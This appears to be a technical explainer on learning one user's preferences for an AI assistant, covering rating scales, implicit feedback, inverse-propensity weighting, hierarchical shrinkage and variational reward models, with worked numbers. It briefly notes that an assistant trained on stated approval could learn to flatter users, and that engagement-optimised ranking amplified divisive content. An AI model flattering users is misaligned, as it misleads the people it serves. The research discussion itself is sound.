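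After the three-day repeat, the memory researchers tested their models only on strong preferences. Slight preferences are still worth including when training a model of one person, but at a lower weight, because by the researchers' figures each carries about a third as much information as a strong one. People also use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), the share of extreme scores ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators judging the aesthetic quality of images. A "much better" from one person may therefore mean no more than a "slightly better" from another.

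Developers should also allow ties. Without that option, a person who likes both answers equally has to pick one at random, and would repeat the choice only half the time. Ties made up 148 of the 821 judgements in the memory experiment. They can also explain much of the disagreement between people. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people comparing research ideas gave exactly the same verdict in only 44% of cases, but they preferred opposite ideas in 10%. But some people overuse ties. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus, which suggests they were missing real differences.

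A person's reasons can resolve confounding, as in the robotics example of the red box, but they are not always reliable. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between two AI responses and then justify their choice. In 200 trials, the next page presented the rejected response as their choice, and participants failed to notice 91% of the time. One praised the substituted text as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. The page showed only one response, so a short reason given while both are visible may be more reliable, but Wu did not test this.

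Another approach is to ask about particular qualities before asking for the overall choice. In *DMoERM* (2024), annotators who first scored five qualities, such as readability and logic, agreed with each other more often about which response was better. But this could make a model of one person less accurate, because a fixed list of criteria may bring people into agreement by steering them all towards the same considerations. If Mara's dislike of jargon is not on the list, she may give it less weight than she normally would.

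## What can be inferred from clicks, follow-up messages and silence?

Repeated questions and written reasons improve explicit feedback, but they demand more attention from users, most of whom give no explicit feedback. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier work suggesting that frequent requests for ratings make people less satisfied. Mara might rate three of the next 300 answers she gets, but she will copy, rephrase or abandon many more.

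Follow-up messages are especially plentiful. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with GPT models. In 30 of them, the user's second message contained feedback, such as praise, a correction, a request for missing detail or a rephrased question. But this feedback is hard to detect automatically. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback messages in the conversations the researchers had labelled in full.

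### Silence is not dislike

In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, Hu, Koren and Volinsky built a television recommender from viewing records alone. Such records contain no dislikes, because someone who has never watched a show may hate it, may not have heard of it, or may be out when it is on. The records are also noisy, since the viewer may be asleep in front of the screen. Software that ignores unwatched shows has only positive examples to learn from, but if it counts them all as dislikes, it will often be wrong.

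Their solution separates the apparent preference, p, from the confidence in it, c:

p = 1 if the person watched any of the show, and 0 otherwise

c = 1 + α · r

Here r is the number of times the person watched the show in full (0.7 if they watched 70% of it once). Training minimises the sum of c · (p − prediction)² over every viewer and every show, plus an L2 penalty. With α = 40, which worked well in the paper's experiments, the squared error for a show watched once in full counts 41 times as much as the squared error for an unwatched one.

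Suppose a viewer has watched only one of 21 crime series, and only once. If we ignore the penalty, the single number that best fits this record is the weighted average of the p values, 41/(41 + 20), or 67%. It would be 35% with α = 10 and 5% with equal weights. The estimate from the same record therefore depends heavily on a constant that the developers choose.

Confidence weighting suits television and music because people return to the same item. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability*, from the music service Deezer, groups listening events by how often the person has played the song and how long ago they last played it, then estimates how predictable people's behaviour is in each group. A ninth play after a one-day gap is reliable feedback, while a fortieth play after a very long gap is much less so. Giving less weight to the unreliable events improved recommendations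 on two datasets. An assistant's answers rarely repeat, so its developers would have to count repeated reactions to a feature of the answers, such as brevity.

### Correcting for uneven reactions

Hu's method gives every unwatched show the same low confidence, but silence is more informative in some situations than in others. People often copy a useful fact or a piece of code but seldom copy a reply in a casual chat, even one they enjoy, so not copying is more informative in the first case. People also react only to what the system shows them, which can create a feedback loop. Statisticians call the resulting distortion selection bias.

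Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, correct for it with inverse-propensity weighting. The propensity is the probability that a particular judgement gets recorded, and the method divides each recorded judgement by it:

corrected average = (1/N) · Σ (rating / propensity)

The sum includes only the answers the person rated, while N is the number of answers they saw. Suppose Mara sees 100 answers, half good and half bad, and is more likely to rate the good ones.

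| | Good answers | Bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Number she sees | 50 | 50 |
| Rating she would give | 5 | 1 |
| Chance that she rates one | 40% | 10% |
| Ratings recorded, on average | 20 | 5 |
| Answers that each rating represents | 2.5 | 10 |

Her true average is 3. The plain average of her 25 ratings is (20 × 5 + 5 × 1)/25 = 4.2, so the assistant looks much better than it is. The corrected average is (20 × 5 × 2.5 + 5 × 1 × 10)/100 = 3.

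The calculation requires the propensities. A developer knows them when the software randomly selects what to show, but has to estimate them when users decide what to rate. One way to estimate them is to apply Bayes' rule, using ratings of a small random sample of answers. In the example, 80% of the recorded ratings are fives and Mara rates 25% of answers. If she also rated some answers picked at random, and half of them got a five, the estimated propensity for a good answer would be 0.8 × 0.25/0.5, or 40%.

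Schnabel and colleagues tested this on more than 300,000 ratings of songs that Yahoo users had chosen for themselves. For the test data, 5,400 of those users each rated ten random songs, and the researchers set aside 5% of these ratings to estimate the propensities. The correction cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. In a smaller experiment, in which 290 people shopped for a coat in a simulated store, it cut the error only from 1.20 to 1.09.

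### Why the correction is unstable for one person

When there are only a few ratings, the large weights that remove the bias also magnify chance. Suppose Mara sees only ten answers, five good and five bad, and rates two of the good ones 5. Each of those ratings has a weight of 2.5, so the corrected average is 2 × 5 × 2.5/10 = 2.5. If she then rates one bad answer 1, the average rises to 3.5, because that rating counts as ten answers even though she has seen only five bad ones.

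A variant called self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights instead of by N, which keeps the result on the rating scale. The average is then 5 without the bad rating and 2.3 with it. There is a 59% chance that she rates none of the five bad answers, and in that case no weighting of her other ratings can show what she thought of them.

The standard error of the first, simpler estimate is about 1.5 points with ten answers, 0.5 with 100 and 0.05 with 10,000. The correction is therefore practical for a streaming service with millions of ratings but too noisy for Mara's assistant. Schnabel and colleagues note that deliberately overestimating the smallest propensities may help, because it limits the largest weights. This brings back some of the bias. If the software assumed that Mara rates 20% of bad answers, the self-normalised average in the 100-answer example would be 3.7.

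One person's propensities, such as how often they copy a response, are just as hard to estimate as their tastes. A developer can use typical values from other users, but these may not fit the person, since some people copy nearly everything into a document and others never copy at all.

### Four explanations for an uncopied answer

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes ImplicitRM, a method for training reward models on behaviour such as copying an answer. The method assumes that a person copies an answer only if they like it and are also disposed to act on it. These two conditions give four groups, which are called latent because the data do not reveal which group an uncopied answer belongs to. One network estimates the chance that the person likes the answer, and another estimates the chance that they are disposed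 to act.

Suppose the first network estimates an 80% chance that Mara likes an answer, and she doesn't copy it. The last two columns show what her silence implies if her chance of acting is 10%, as in a casual chat, or 90%, as with a factual question.

| Group | Likes the answer | Disposed to act | Probability in a casual chat | Probability for a factual question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | 0% | 0% |
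| Negative and active | No | Yes | 2% | 64% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | 78% | 29% |
| Negative and passive | No | No | 20% | 7% |

In the casual chat, silence lowers the estimated probability that she liked the answer only slightly, from 80% to 78%. For the factual question, silence lowers it to 29%. Training uses these probabilities as soft labels, updates both networks and repeats.

The method is provably unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, but we can't tell whether they are from copies alone. If Mara copies 8% of answers, she may like 80% of them and copy 10% of those, or like 10% and copy 80% of those. Distinguishing between the two explanations requires other information, such as a few explicit ratings.

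In tests on three datasets, ImplicitRM explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in the true labels. Treating every uncopied answer as a dislike explained 12%, 15% and 55%, while the best competing methods reached 28%, 48% and 75%. The copies were simulated by hiding some of the positive ratings in explicit feedback, so a copy always meant approval. Real users also copy an answer to show a colleague how bad it is. The tests also don't show how well ImplicitRM would learn one person's taste, because they measured how well it recovered the datasets' general labels.

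### Mouse movements and gaze

Chang and colleagues looked for evidence in how people read. They paid crowd workers to ask language models about topics from Wikipedia, and recorded their mouse position and, through a webcam, their gaze about ten times a second. After removing careless work, they had data from 59 people. In 695 comparisons, a person read two answers side by side and chose one.

Reward models given only the text predicted about 55% of these choices. A model that used 50 measurements, mostly of mouse and gaze, predicted 64%. The 64% is probably too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they then tested the model on. A model that used every measurement predicted 60.7%.

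People tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and to read further into it. Mouse movements were more informative than gaze, partly because readers have to move the mouse to scroll through a long answer. But some people read steadily to the end, some reread earlier passages and some barely read at all, so a long pause from one person may mean the same as a brief glance from another.

Even at 64% accuracy, detecting a weak taste would take about 13 times as many inferred choices as explicit ones, by the same calculation as for slips and if the errors are random. The model also needs data on how someone reads an answer before it can make a prediction, so it can't pick the best of several unseen answers. It can label past answers for training another model. The workers had agreed to be recorded, and the researchers warn that their results could encourage companies to track people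 who haven't agreed.

### Follow-up requests as a direction

A request such as "make it shorter" is more specific than a pause. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, turn such requests into a setting for one user without training a reward model. While a language model writes, its state at each step is a long list of numbers. UPSHIFT records the state for the first answer in a conversation, h₀, and for an answer written after the user's follow-ups, h₁. It averages the difference over the user's S conversations:

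v = (1/S) · Σ (h₁ − h₀)

When the user asks something new, the software adds a small multiple of v to the model's state. If Mara often asks for shorter answers, v should push the model towards brevity, while changes specific to one topic should mostly average out. If those changes are independent, the leftover noise is about 2.4 times as large with S = 10 conversations as with the 60 the researchers used.

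The method was tested on 40 users simulated by a language model, and a second model that knew each user's profile judged the results. On new topics, the best version rated 240 to 250 Elo points higher than the unmodified assistant, which corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons.

Much of this gain doesn't seem to be personal. When the researchers gave five of the users other people's directions, each user's own direction was better by only 32 to 105 points, or 55% to 65% of comparisons won. Most of the simulated users may have wanted similar changes, in which case part of v describes what people in general ask for. A single direction also can't represent a preference that depends on the task, such as Mara's wish for short answers at work and full explanations when she is studying.

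### Is feedback in chat logs useful for training?

Liu and colleagues asked whether the content of complaints can improve a language model for everyone. For each answer that had drawn a complaint, GPT-4o-mini wrote one replacement using the complaint and another using only the original question. On one set of chats, a public reward model scored the complaint-based replacement higher only 48% of the time when its input included the complaint, and 19% when it did not.

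They then trained two small models on each kind of replacement. Using complaints mostly raised scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short test questions, but lowered them on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. With complaints from WildChat, for example, Mistral-7B's score rose from 5.77 to 6.32 on MT-Bench and fell from 51.7 to 31.8 on WildBench. The researchers suggest that learning to guess unstated wishes may make a model follow clear instructions less closely. Praise was also unreliable, since some users praised a model for producing harmful material that it should have refused to write.

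*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) replies that the usual automatic judges miss the benefit. The researchers had language models revise answers with and without the user's complaint, then used an AI judge to check whether each revision fixed the problem. On 1,000 examples from real chats, including the complaint raised the success rate of Gemini-3-Flash from 70% to 89%, and that of the much smaller Qwen3-8B from 26% to 53%.

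The next test used the cases in which only the revision that used the complaint had fixed the problem. A judge that saw the question and both revisions, but not the complaint, preferred the successful revision in only 34% of Gemini's cases and 54% of Qwen's. In a related test on answers with deliberate errors, the failed revisions contained more stylistic changes, which the judge seemed to favour.

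This weakens the evidence from Liu's reward model, but it doesn't overturn the training results, because Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models. The success rates they report are also uncertain, because the AI judge's verdicts on real chats agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). It is also unsurprising that a model addresses a complaint more often after reading it.

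Neither experiment tests whether complaints help to model one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed about half of the feedback because it would not apply to every user who asked the same question. Their example is someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Training a reward model for one person requires this kind of message, though the message leaves open whether the user is vegan or is cooking for a vegan guest.

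### When behaviour and considered preference diverge

All these methods assume that people's actions reflect what they want. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who absent-mindedly finishes a bowl of potato chips. A host who refills the bowl may make the guest less happy.

In their model, a user views items one after another. Each item is worth v on average for as long as the user still wants more, and after each item there is a probability q that they do. Time spent elsewhere would be worth W per item. Once the user has had enough, there is a probability p at each step that impulse carries them on to another item that they don't value. The expected session length T and net value S are

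T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The user stays away altogether if S would be negative. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, making the content harder to put down has these effects:

| Chance of continuing on impulse (p) | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 |

A platform that tracks session length sees steady improvement until the user quits. It could also reach nine items by making content that holds the user's real interest for longer (p = 0 and q = 8/9), which would make the session worth 9 instead of 1. The platform can't tell these two cases apart from session length, even if it only wants its users to be happy. A long conversation with an assistant is even more ambiguous, since Mara may keep writing only because the first three answers were wrong.

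In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report field evidence of such a gap from a February 2023 study of 806 Twitter users. For each person, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm ranked highest and the ten latest from accounts the person followed. The algorithm's ranking relied on predicted engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it. Participants then rated the tweets in random order, without being told which set each came from.

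The tweets that the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Participants did not prefer the political tweets it chose, although earlier experiments at Twitter had found that ranking by engagement made people spend more time on the site. The gap between time spent and preference may be smaller for an assistant's users, who usually come with a task to finish, but the study shows that time spent is a poor substitute for asking people what they prefer.

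Asking people what they want introduces its own bias. Re-ranking the same tweets by how much participants said they wanted to see them reduced anger and hostility, but it may have favoured tweets that people already agreed with. An assistant trained on stated approval could similarly learn to flatter. Stated preferences are still useful for checking what behaviour means. If Mara's assistant occasionally asked her about a randomly chosen answer, whether or not she had reacted to it, it would gradually learn how often she likes the answers she ignores.

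## How does a prior learned from other people reduce the error?

A developer with data from many users can estimate what people usually want and how much they differ, then use those estimates as a shared prior for each new person. This prior can replace the one implied by an L2 penalty, under which the typical person is indifferent.

### Combining one person's choices with everyone else's

Statisticians build such a prior with a hierarchical model, which has two levels. At the upper level, each person's true weight θ comes from a population with mean μ and standard deviation τ. (This τ is unrelated to the penalty strength used in training.) At the lower level, the person chooses according to that weight, and the estimate from those choices alone, θ̂, has a standard error of s:

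θ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

θ̂ ~ Normal(θ, s²)

Bayes' rule combines the two levels by multiplying their densities. The result is another normal distribution, whose mean is an average of μ and θ̂. Each counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by the variance:

pooled estimate = (μ/τ² + θ̂/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²) = (1 − w) · μ + w · θ̂

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

This is called partial pooling, or shrinkage. The weight w is the share of the estimate that comes from the person's own data. Someone who has given no feedback gets the population mean. As they give more comparisons, s falls and w approaches 1.

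Suppose the population mean for short answers is 0.5 and τ is also 0.5, so 95% of people choose the short answer between 38% and 81% of the time. Mara's squared standard error is 0.625, which gives w = 0.25/0.875, or 0.29. Her estimate shrinks from 1.39 to about 0.75, and the predicted chance that she chooses the short answer falls from 80% to 68%. The 95% interval for that chance narrows from 46–95% to 48–83%.

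These figures assume that the uncertainty from ten choices is normally distributed. Under the exact Bradley–Terry probabilities, her most likely weight is 0.78, so the approximation adds little error. If she had picked the short answer all ten times, her most likely weight with the prior would be 1.12, which means a 75% chance of picking the short answer. Maximum likelihood would give an infinite weight.

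The prior has a precision of 1/0.25 = 4, and each of Mara's choices adds 0.16, so the prior carries as much weight as 25 comparisons. Her own data would get half the weight after 25 comparisons, and 47% after 22, the number per person in PRISM.

The population figures μ and τ both come from everyone's data. People's separate estimates vary because their tastes differ and because each estimate contains error, so the variance across people is about τ² + s². In this example it would be 0.875, and subtracting the 0.625 due to error leaves 0.25 for τ². In practice, software fits the individual and population levels together. This works even when some people's separate estimates are infinite, and it can allow for uncertainty about μ and τ.

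### Lower total error, but not for everyone

The calculation so far assumes that tastes follow a normal distribution. In 1961, Willard James and Charles Stein proved that a form of shrinkage works without this assumption. Their estimator applies to three or more quantities, each measured once with a standard error of 1:

estimate for person i = μ + (1 − (k − 2)/S) · (Xᵢ − μ)

Here k is the number of people, Xᵢ is the measurement for person i, μ is any initial guess, and S is the sum of (Xᵢ − μ)² over all k people. The raw measurements have an expected total squared error of k. The James–Stein estimator has a lower expected total whatever the true values are, and that total falls to 2 if μ equals everyone's true value.

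Efron and Morris (1975) show in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and Its Generalizations* that this is another form of partial pooling. With s = 1, the population mean should get a weight of 1/(1 + τ²). The spread τ is unknown, but (k − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of that weight. The hierarchical model therefore leads to the formula, but the guarantee holds even when the model is wrong.

They tested the method on 18 baseball players, using each player's batting average (hits divided by attempts) after 45 attempts to predict his average for the rest of the 1970 season. Their version shrinks each player's average towards the group average, which got 79% of the weight. Total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the estimates improved for 15 of the 18 players.

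One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an unusually good hitter. He had averaged .400 and went on to average .346. The shrunken estimate for him was .290, which is slightly further from .346 than .400 is.

The theorem guarantees a lower expected error on average across people, but not for each person. According to Efron and Morris, shrinkage in a group of k people can multiply one person's expected squared error by as much as k/4. This worst case occurs only when that person is extremely far from everyone else (about 32 standard errors in a group of 1,000). But an assistant's user has little reason to care that errors fell on average if the error in their own estimate rose.

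In the hierarchical model with known μ and τ, pooling lowers a person's expected squared error if their true weight is within √(2τ² + s²) of the population mean. After ten comparisons s² is about 0.5, so the limit in this example is 1.0, or two population standard deviations. About 95% of people fall within it. For someone exactly at the mean, pooling reduces the typical error from 0.65 to 0.24.

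### The person who wants the opposite

Jonas, another fictional user, has a true weight of −1. He likes long answers and picks the short one 27% of the time. After ten comparisons, his own choices make up 0.33 of the pooled estimate, which averages 0.5 − 0.33 × 1.5, or almost zero. An assistant using it would treat him as indifferent to length. After fifty comparisons the average estimate is −0.57, which still implies a 36% chance that he will pick the short answer. Pooling raises the typical error in his estimate after ten comparisons from 0.71 to 1.03.

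Under the assumed population, only about one person in 740 has a weight as low as Jonas's, so the model attributes most of his long choices to luck. This is usually correct if tastes follow that distribution, but there may be many more people like Jonas than a normal curve predicts.

Efron and Morris recommend limited-translation estimators, which cap how far shrinkage can move an estimate away from the person's own data. In the baseball example, a cap of 0.68 standard errors changed Clemente's estimate from .290 to .351, very close to his later average. The cap also cut the worst possible expected error for a single player from 4.6 times the level without shrinkage to 1.5 times, while keeping 80% of the error reduction from shrinkage.

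The cap on shrinkage increases the error for people who only look unusual. Thurman Munson averaged .178 in his first 45 attempts and .316 afterwards, so full shrinkage made his estimate more accurate. His error was 2.17 standard errors without shrinkage, 1.08 with full shrinkage and 1.49 with capped shrinkage. Efron and Morris knew from other seasons that Clemente was exceptional, but an assistant with only ten choices from a new user has no such record to show whether that user is unusual.

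A heavy-tailed prior adjusts the shrinkage automatically. It gives extreme weights a higher probability than a normal distribution does, so strong evidence of an unusual taste can override the prior. A mixture prior describes the population as several groups, for example 90% of people with weights centred on 0.5 and 10% with weights centred on −1, each group with a spread of 0.5. The person's choices then also help determine which group they belong to.

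The table compares these methods for Jonas, assuming his own choices imply a weight of exactly −1. The heavy-tailed example is a Cauchy distribution with the same centre and a scale of 0.5, and its row gives the most probable weight.

| Method | Weight after 10 comparisons | Weight after 50 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| No pooling | −1.00 (27% short) | −1.00 (27% short) |
| Normal prior | 0.01 (50%) | −0.57 (36%) |
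| Normal prior with a cap of 0.68 standard errors | −0.52 (37%) | −0.78 (31%) |
| Heavy-tailed prior | 0.02 (50%) | −0.87 (30%) |
| Mixture of two groups | −0.32 (42%) | −0.88 (29%) |

The first row looks perfect only because the example leaves out chance, which would typically move a ten-choice estimate by 0.71. The heavy-tailed prior doesn't help Jonas at ten comparisons, because ten choices are too little evidence that he is unusual. The mixture helps sooner, but only because other people like him have already given enough feedback for the software to identify their group.

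### When the spread is wrong

Shrinkage also depends on a good estimate of τ. The next table shows the effect on Mara's estimate, and on the population as a whole, if the true spread is 0.5 but the software uses a different value. In this example, everyone has made ten comparisons and has the same standard error as Mara.

| Assumed τ | Mara's weight | Typical error across people | True weights inside the 95% intervals |
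|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.58 (64% short) | 0.46 | 69% |
| 0.5 (correct) | 0.75 (68%) | 0.42 | 95% |
| 1 | 1.05 (74%) | 0.52 | 98% |
| No pooling | 1.39 (80%) | 0.79 | 95% |

Even a prior with half or double the right spread gives a much smaller average error than no prior. The intervals are more sensitive to a wrong spread. When the assumed spread is too small, they are too narrow and miss nearly a third of people instead of the intended one in twenty. People like Jonas are affected most. With τ = 0.25, his average estimate would still be close to zero after fifty comparisons.

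Such mistakes are likely when there are few users. With 20 users who have made ten comparisons each, there is about a one in five chance that their estimated rewards vary no more than error alone would explain. The estimate of τ² is then zero, and every user gets the same estimated reward. With 200 users, the 95% interval for τ runs from about 0.3 to 0.65.

The prior may also come from the wrong population. If paid annotators provide most of the feedback, μ and τ describe annotators, and adding more annotators does not correct the prior for ordinary users.

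### Short questionnaires in market research

Market researchers faced the same shortage of data decades ago, when companies had little data on each customer but did not want to treat all customers alike. In conjoint analysis, people judge hypothetical products that differ in attributes such as price and size, and the researcher estimates how much each attribute matters to each person. These individual weights are called partworths. In *Hierarchical Bayes*, Allenby and Rossi trace the earliest impact of Bayesian methods in marketing to models of this kind, including work by Allenby and Ginter in 1995.

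Lenk and colleagues explain in *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis* that a prior learned from other people lets researchers ask each person fewer questions. Older methods such as least squares need more answers from each person than there are attributes. A product with many attributes therefore requires a long questionnaire, which fewer people complete and which can bias the answers of those who do. A hierarchical model has no such minimum because it uses the population distribution to estimate whatever a person's own answers don't determine.

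A prior learned from other people offers a provisional solution to the confounding problem, in which Mara's short answers were also the informal ones. Suppose other people's weights for length have a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5, while their weights for informality have a mean of zero and a spread of 0.2. The pooled estimates for Mara are then 0.74 for length and 0.04 for informality. With these estimates, the model would predict a 67% chance that she chooses a short formal answer over a long informal one, compared with 50% under an L2 penalty.

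That is a better guess for most people, but other users supplied all the evidence for how to divide the credit between length and tone. If Mara cares only about tone, more comparisons of the same kind make the prediction worse. After a thousand comparisons, the length weight would reach 1.25, and the model would give the short formal answer a 76% chance.

### Variational preference learning

A neural reward model has too many weights for developers to specify a mean and a spread for each one by hand. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, summarise each person in a user code z, a short list of numbers. One network, the encoder, reads several of a person's comparisons and outputs a normal distribution q(z) over the codes that might describe them. A second network, the decoder, scores a response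 given the code. Training both networks on many users maximises

average log-probability of a person's choices given z − β · KL(q(z) ‖ Normal(0, 1))

The KL term penalises codes that differ from a standard normal distribution, which acts as the prior. That distribution is fixed, but the decoder learns from everybody's data which tastes the codes represent. A new user answers two to eight questions from a known set, and one pass through the encoder produces their code without further training.

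Poddar and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who each chose answers by a single quality, such as helpfulness or honesty, as scored by GPT-4. Using a small GPT-2 model, the method reached 75% accuracy with two types of user, compared with 50% for a shared reward model. With four types, it reached 61%, compared with 53%. The researchers had removed pairs on which all the users agreed, so a shared model could not do well. Telling two types of user apart is also much easier than describing a real person.

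The networks can also learn to ignore the code. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that the encoder often gave every user the same distribution, a failure known as posterior collapse. They suggest that noisy choices make the codes unreliable early in training, so the decoder stops using them, and that the decoder can predict many choices from the full prompt and response alone. Once the code has no effect on the predictions, training can reduce the KL penalty to zero by making every code match the prior.

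A collapsed model behaves like a shared reward model, much as a hierarchical model does when it estimates τ as zero. In Kim and Kim's tests with four types of user, none of the code's dimensions varied between users at any of the three penalty strengths they tried. Accuracy was about 57%, the same as for a shared model. With two types, the code sometimes stayed active but hardly improved accuracy. In one setting, 88% of its dimensions varied between users, yet accuracy was 62.4%, compared with 62.3% for the shared model.

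Developers can detect collapse by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in all of a person's comparisons. This creates a fictitious user with exactly opposite tastes, who should get a very different code. Kim and Kim observed that in a working model, the swap flipped the sign of the code's mean but left its variance unchanged. They then added a training penalty for pairs of codes that fail to mirror each other in this way.

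With this penalty and two changes to the networks, no setting collapsed. Accuracy rose to about 62% with four user types, but only to 63–64% with two. All the users were simulated, and each had a single fixed priority.

### Representing each user as a distribution

Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, also use an encoder, but they connect it to a few shared base reward functions. Their method, VRF, converts each of a person's comparisons into a normal distribution with mean mᵢ and variance vᵢ, then combines them by precision:

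user's mean = Σ(mᵢ/vᵢ) / Σ(1/vᵢ)

user's variance = 1 / Σ(1/vᵢ)

This is the same rule that combined Mara's estimate with the population mean. An ambiguous comparison gets a large variance, so it has little influence. Each base reward function has its own normal distribution in the same space, and a function gets more weight when its distribution is closer to the user's. These base distributions also form a mixture prior, which training adjusts to fit the population.

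Lee and colleagues compared this learned prior with the standard normal prior used in variational preference learning (VPL in the table). The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly, averaged over users in the training data and new users.

| Dataset | Shared model | VPL | VRF, standard normal prior | VRF, learned mixture prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, most varied users | 90.4 | 86.6 | 91.7 | 95.3 |
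| Reddit TL;DR, 150 comparisons per user | 60.9 | 57.7 | 61.1 | 62.9 |
| PRISM | 60.1 | 59.2 | 60.2 | 61.8 |

Without its learned prior, VRF had almost no advantage over a shared model on the two datasets from real people. Removing some of its other components lowered performance by a similar amount, so the prior is necessary for the gain but doesn't explain all of it. On PRISM, VRF's lead over the best competing method was largest, at 1.9 points, when a new user had supplied only one comparison, which is when a good prior should help most.

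VRF also moves uncertain predictions towards 50%. It divides the predicted difference in reward between two answers by √(1 + πσ²/8), where σ² measures how much this difference varies across the base functions. Suppose two functions have equal weight for a user, and one scores the first answer 3 points higher than the second while the other scores it 1 point lower. The average difference is 1 and σ² is 4, so the predicted chance of the user choosing the first answer falls from 73% to 65%.

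On PRISM, a prior learned from other people helped reduce the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies from 0.084 for a shared model to 0.027. On TL;DR, the gap shrank when users had 100 comparisons each but grew slightly when they had 150.

Both measures of uncertainty have weaknesses. The σ² in the example would be just as large for someone known to value both qualities equally, so it doesn't distinguish varied tastes from unknown ones. Each new comparison, even one that contradicts all the others, reduces the user's variance, because the formula doesn't account for differences between the means.

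### Bayesian Pairwise Merging

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) returns to explicit Bayesian inference with Bayesian Pairwise Merging. This method starts with a library of small expert models, each trained to score well on one measure of quality, such as the coherence of a story. It estimates how much a person cares about each measure, then blends the experts' parameters in those proportions. The libraries contain 29 experts for summarising radiology reports, 21 for captioning images and 16 for writing stories.

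The weights are positive and add up to 1. Their prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which describes random proportions, centred on equal weights. A second prior covers how decisively the person chooses. Software samples from the posterior, the distribution of the weights given the person's choices, and uses its mean for the blend. Someone who has made no choices therefore gets an equal blend.

All users share this prior, which stabilises the estimates but contains nothing learned from other people's preferences. Shen and colleagues set its spread from how the quality scores vary together across sample outputs.

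With 100 comparisons from each simulated user, the personalised blend beat the equal blend in 92% of decided comparisons for summaries, 77% for captions and 64% for stories. These figures exclude ties and cases where the judge, a language model playing the user, changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. Counting each of those as half a win reduces the figure for summaries to 76%. In a small human test, one of the researchers followed two sets of instructions about captions, and each time strongly preferred the blend fitted to those instructions.

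Maximum likelihood, which uses no prior, often did better still. At 100 comparisons, users preferred its blends to the Bayesian ones in 72% of decided comparisons for summaries, 55% for captions and 57% for stories. But the Bayesian weights varied only about a third to three-fifths as much as the maximum likelihood weights between samples of a user's feedback.

An accurate set of weights may not produce the best blend. For image captions, when the researchers scored the available models with each set of estimated weights, a single expert scored higher than the personalised blend in 125 of 126 cases. Shrinking towards an equal blend may therefore weaken the effect of personalisation more than it reduces harmful errors.

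The posterior also gives an interval for each weight (scaled by how decisively the person chooses). In a test by Shen and colleagues, the 90% intervals contained the true value 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. However, they simulated the users from the same prior and choice model that the method assumes, so the test shows only that the calculation works when its assumptions are true.

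Intervals computed from the prior alone, without the users' choices, did just as well. They covered 89.8% and 89.9% of the true values and were slightly narrower on average. So the good coverage at these sample sizes comes largely from the prior. With 29 weights to estimate, ten comparisons give no direct evidence about most directions in weight space. Shen and colleagues prove that only the prior's assumptions can link those directions to what the person's choices have revealed.

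Further simulations varied the assumptions, with 10, 25 or 100 comparisons per user. Reversing 15% of the choices at random barely changed the coverage of the weights. When the prior overstated how alike users were (twice the correct Dirichlet concentration), coverage fell to between 71% and 77%. It fell to about 81% for story writing when users cared mainly about three qualities. Coverage stayed above 93% for users who cared mainly about one quality, but that figure is an average over all the weights, so coverage of the most important weight could be lower.

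## How do shared reward dimensions cut the number of answers needed?

A prior improves the estimate of each weight but doesn't reduce the number of weights. Bayesian Pairwise Merging had to estimate up to 29 weights from one person's choices, and a reward model that uses LLaMA 7B's features has 4,096. If people's tastes differ mainly in a few respects, such as length, tone and technical detail, a developer can learn those respects from everyone's data and then estimate only how much each person cares about each one.

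The factorised reward puts this into a formula:

r(x, y) = w₁ · φ₁(x, y) + w₂ · φ₂(x, y) + … + w_J · φ_J(x, y)

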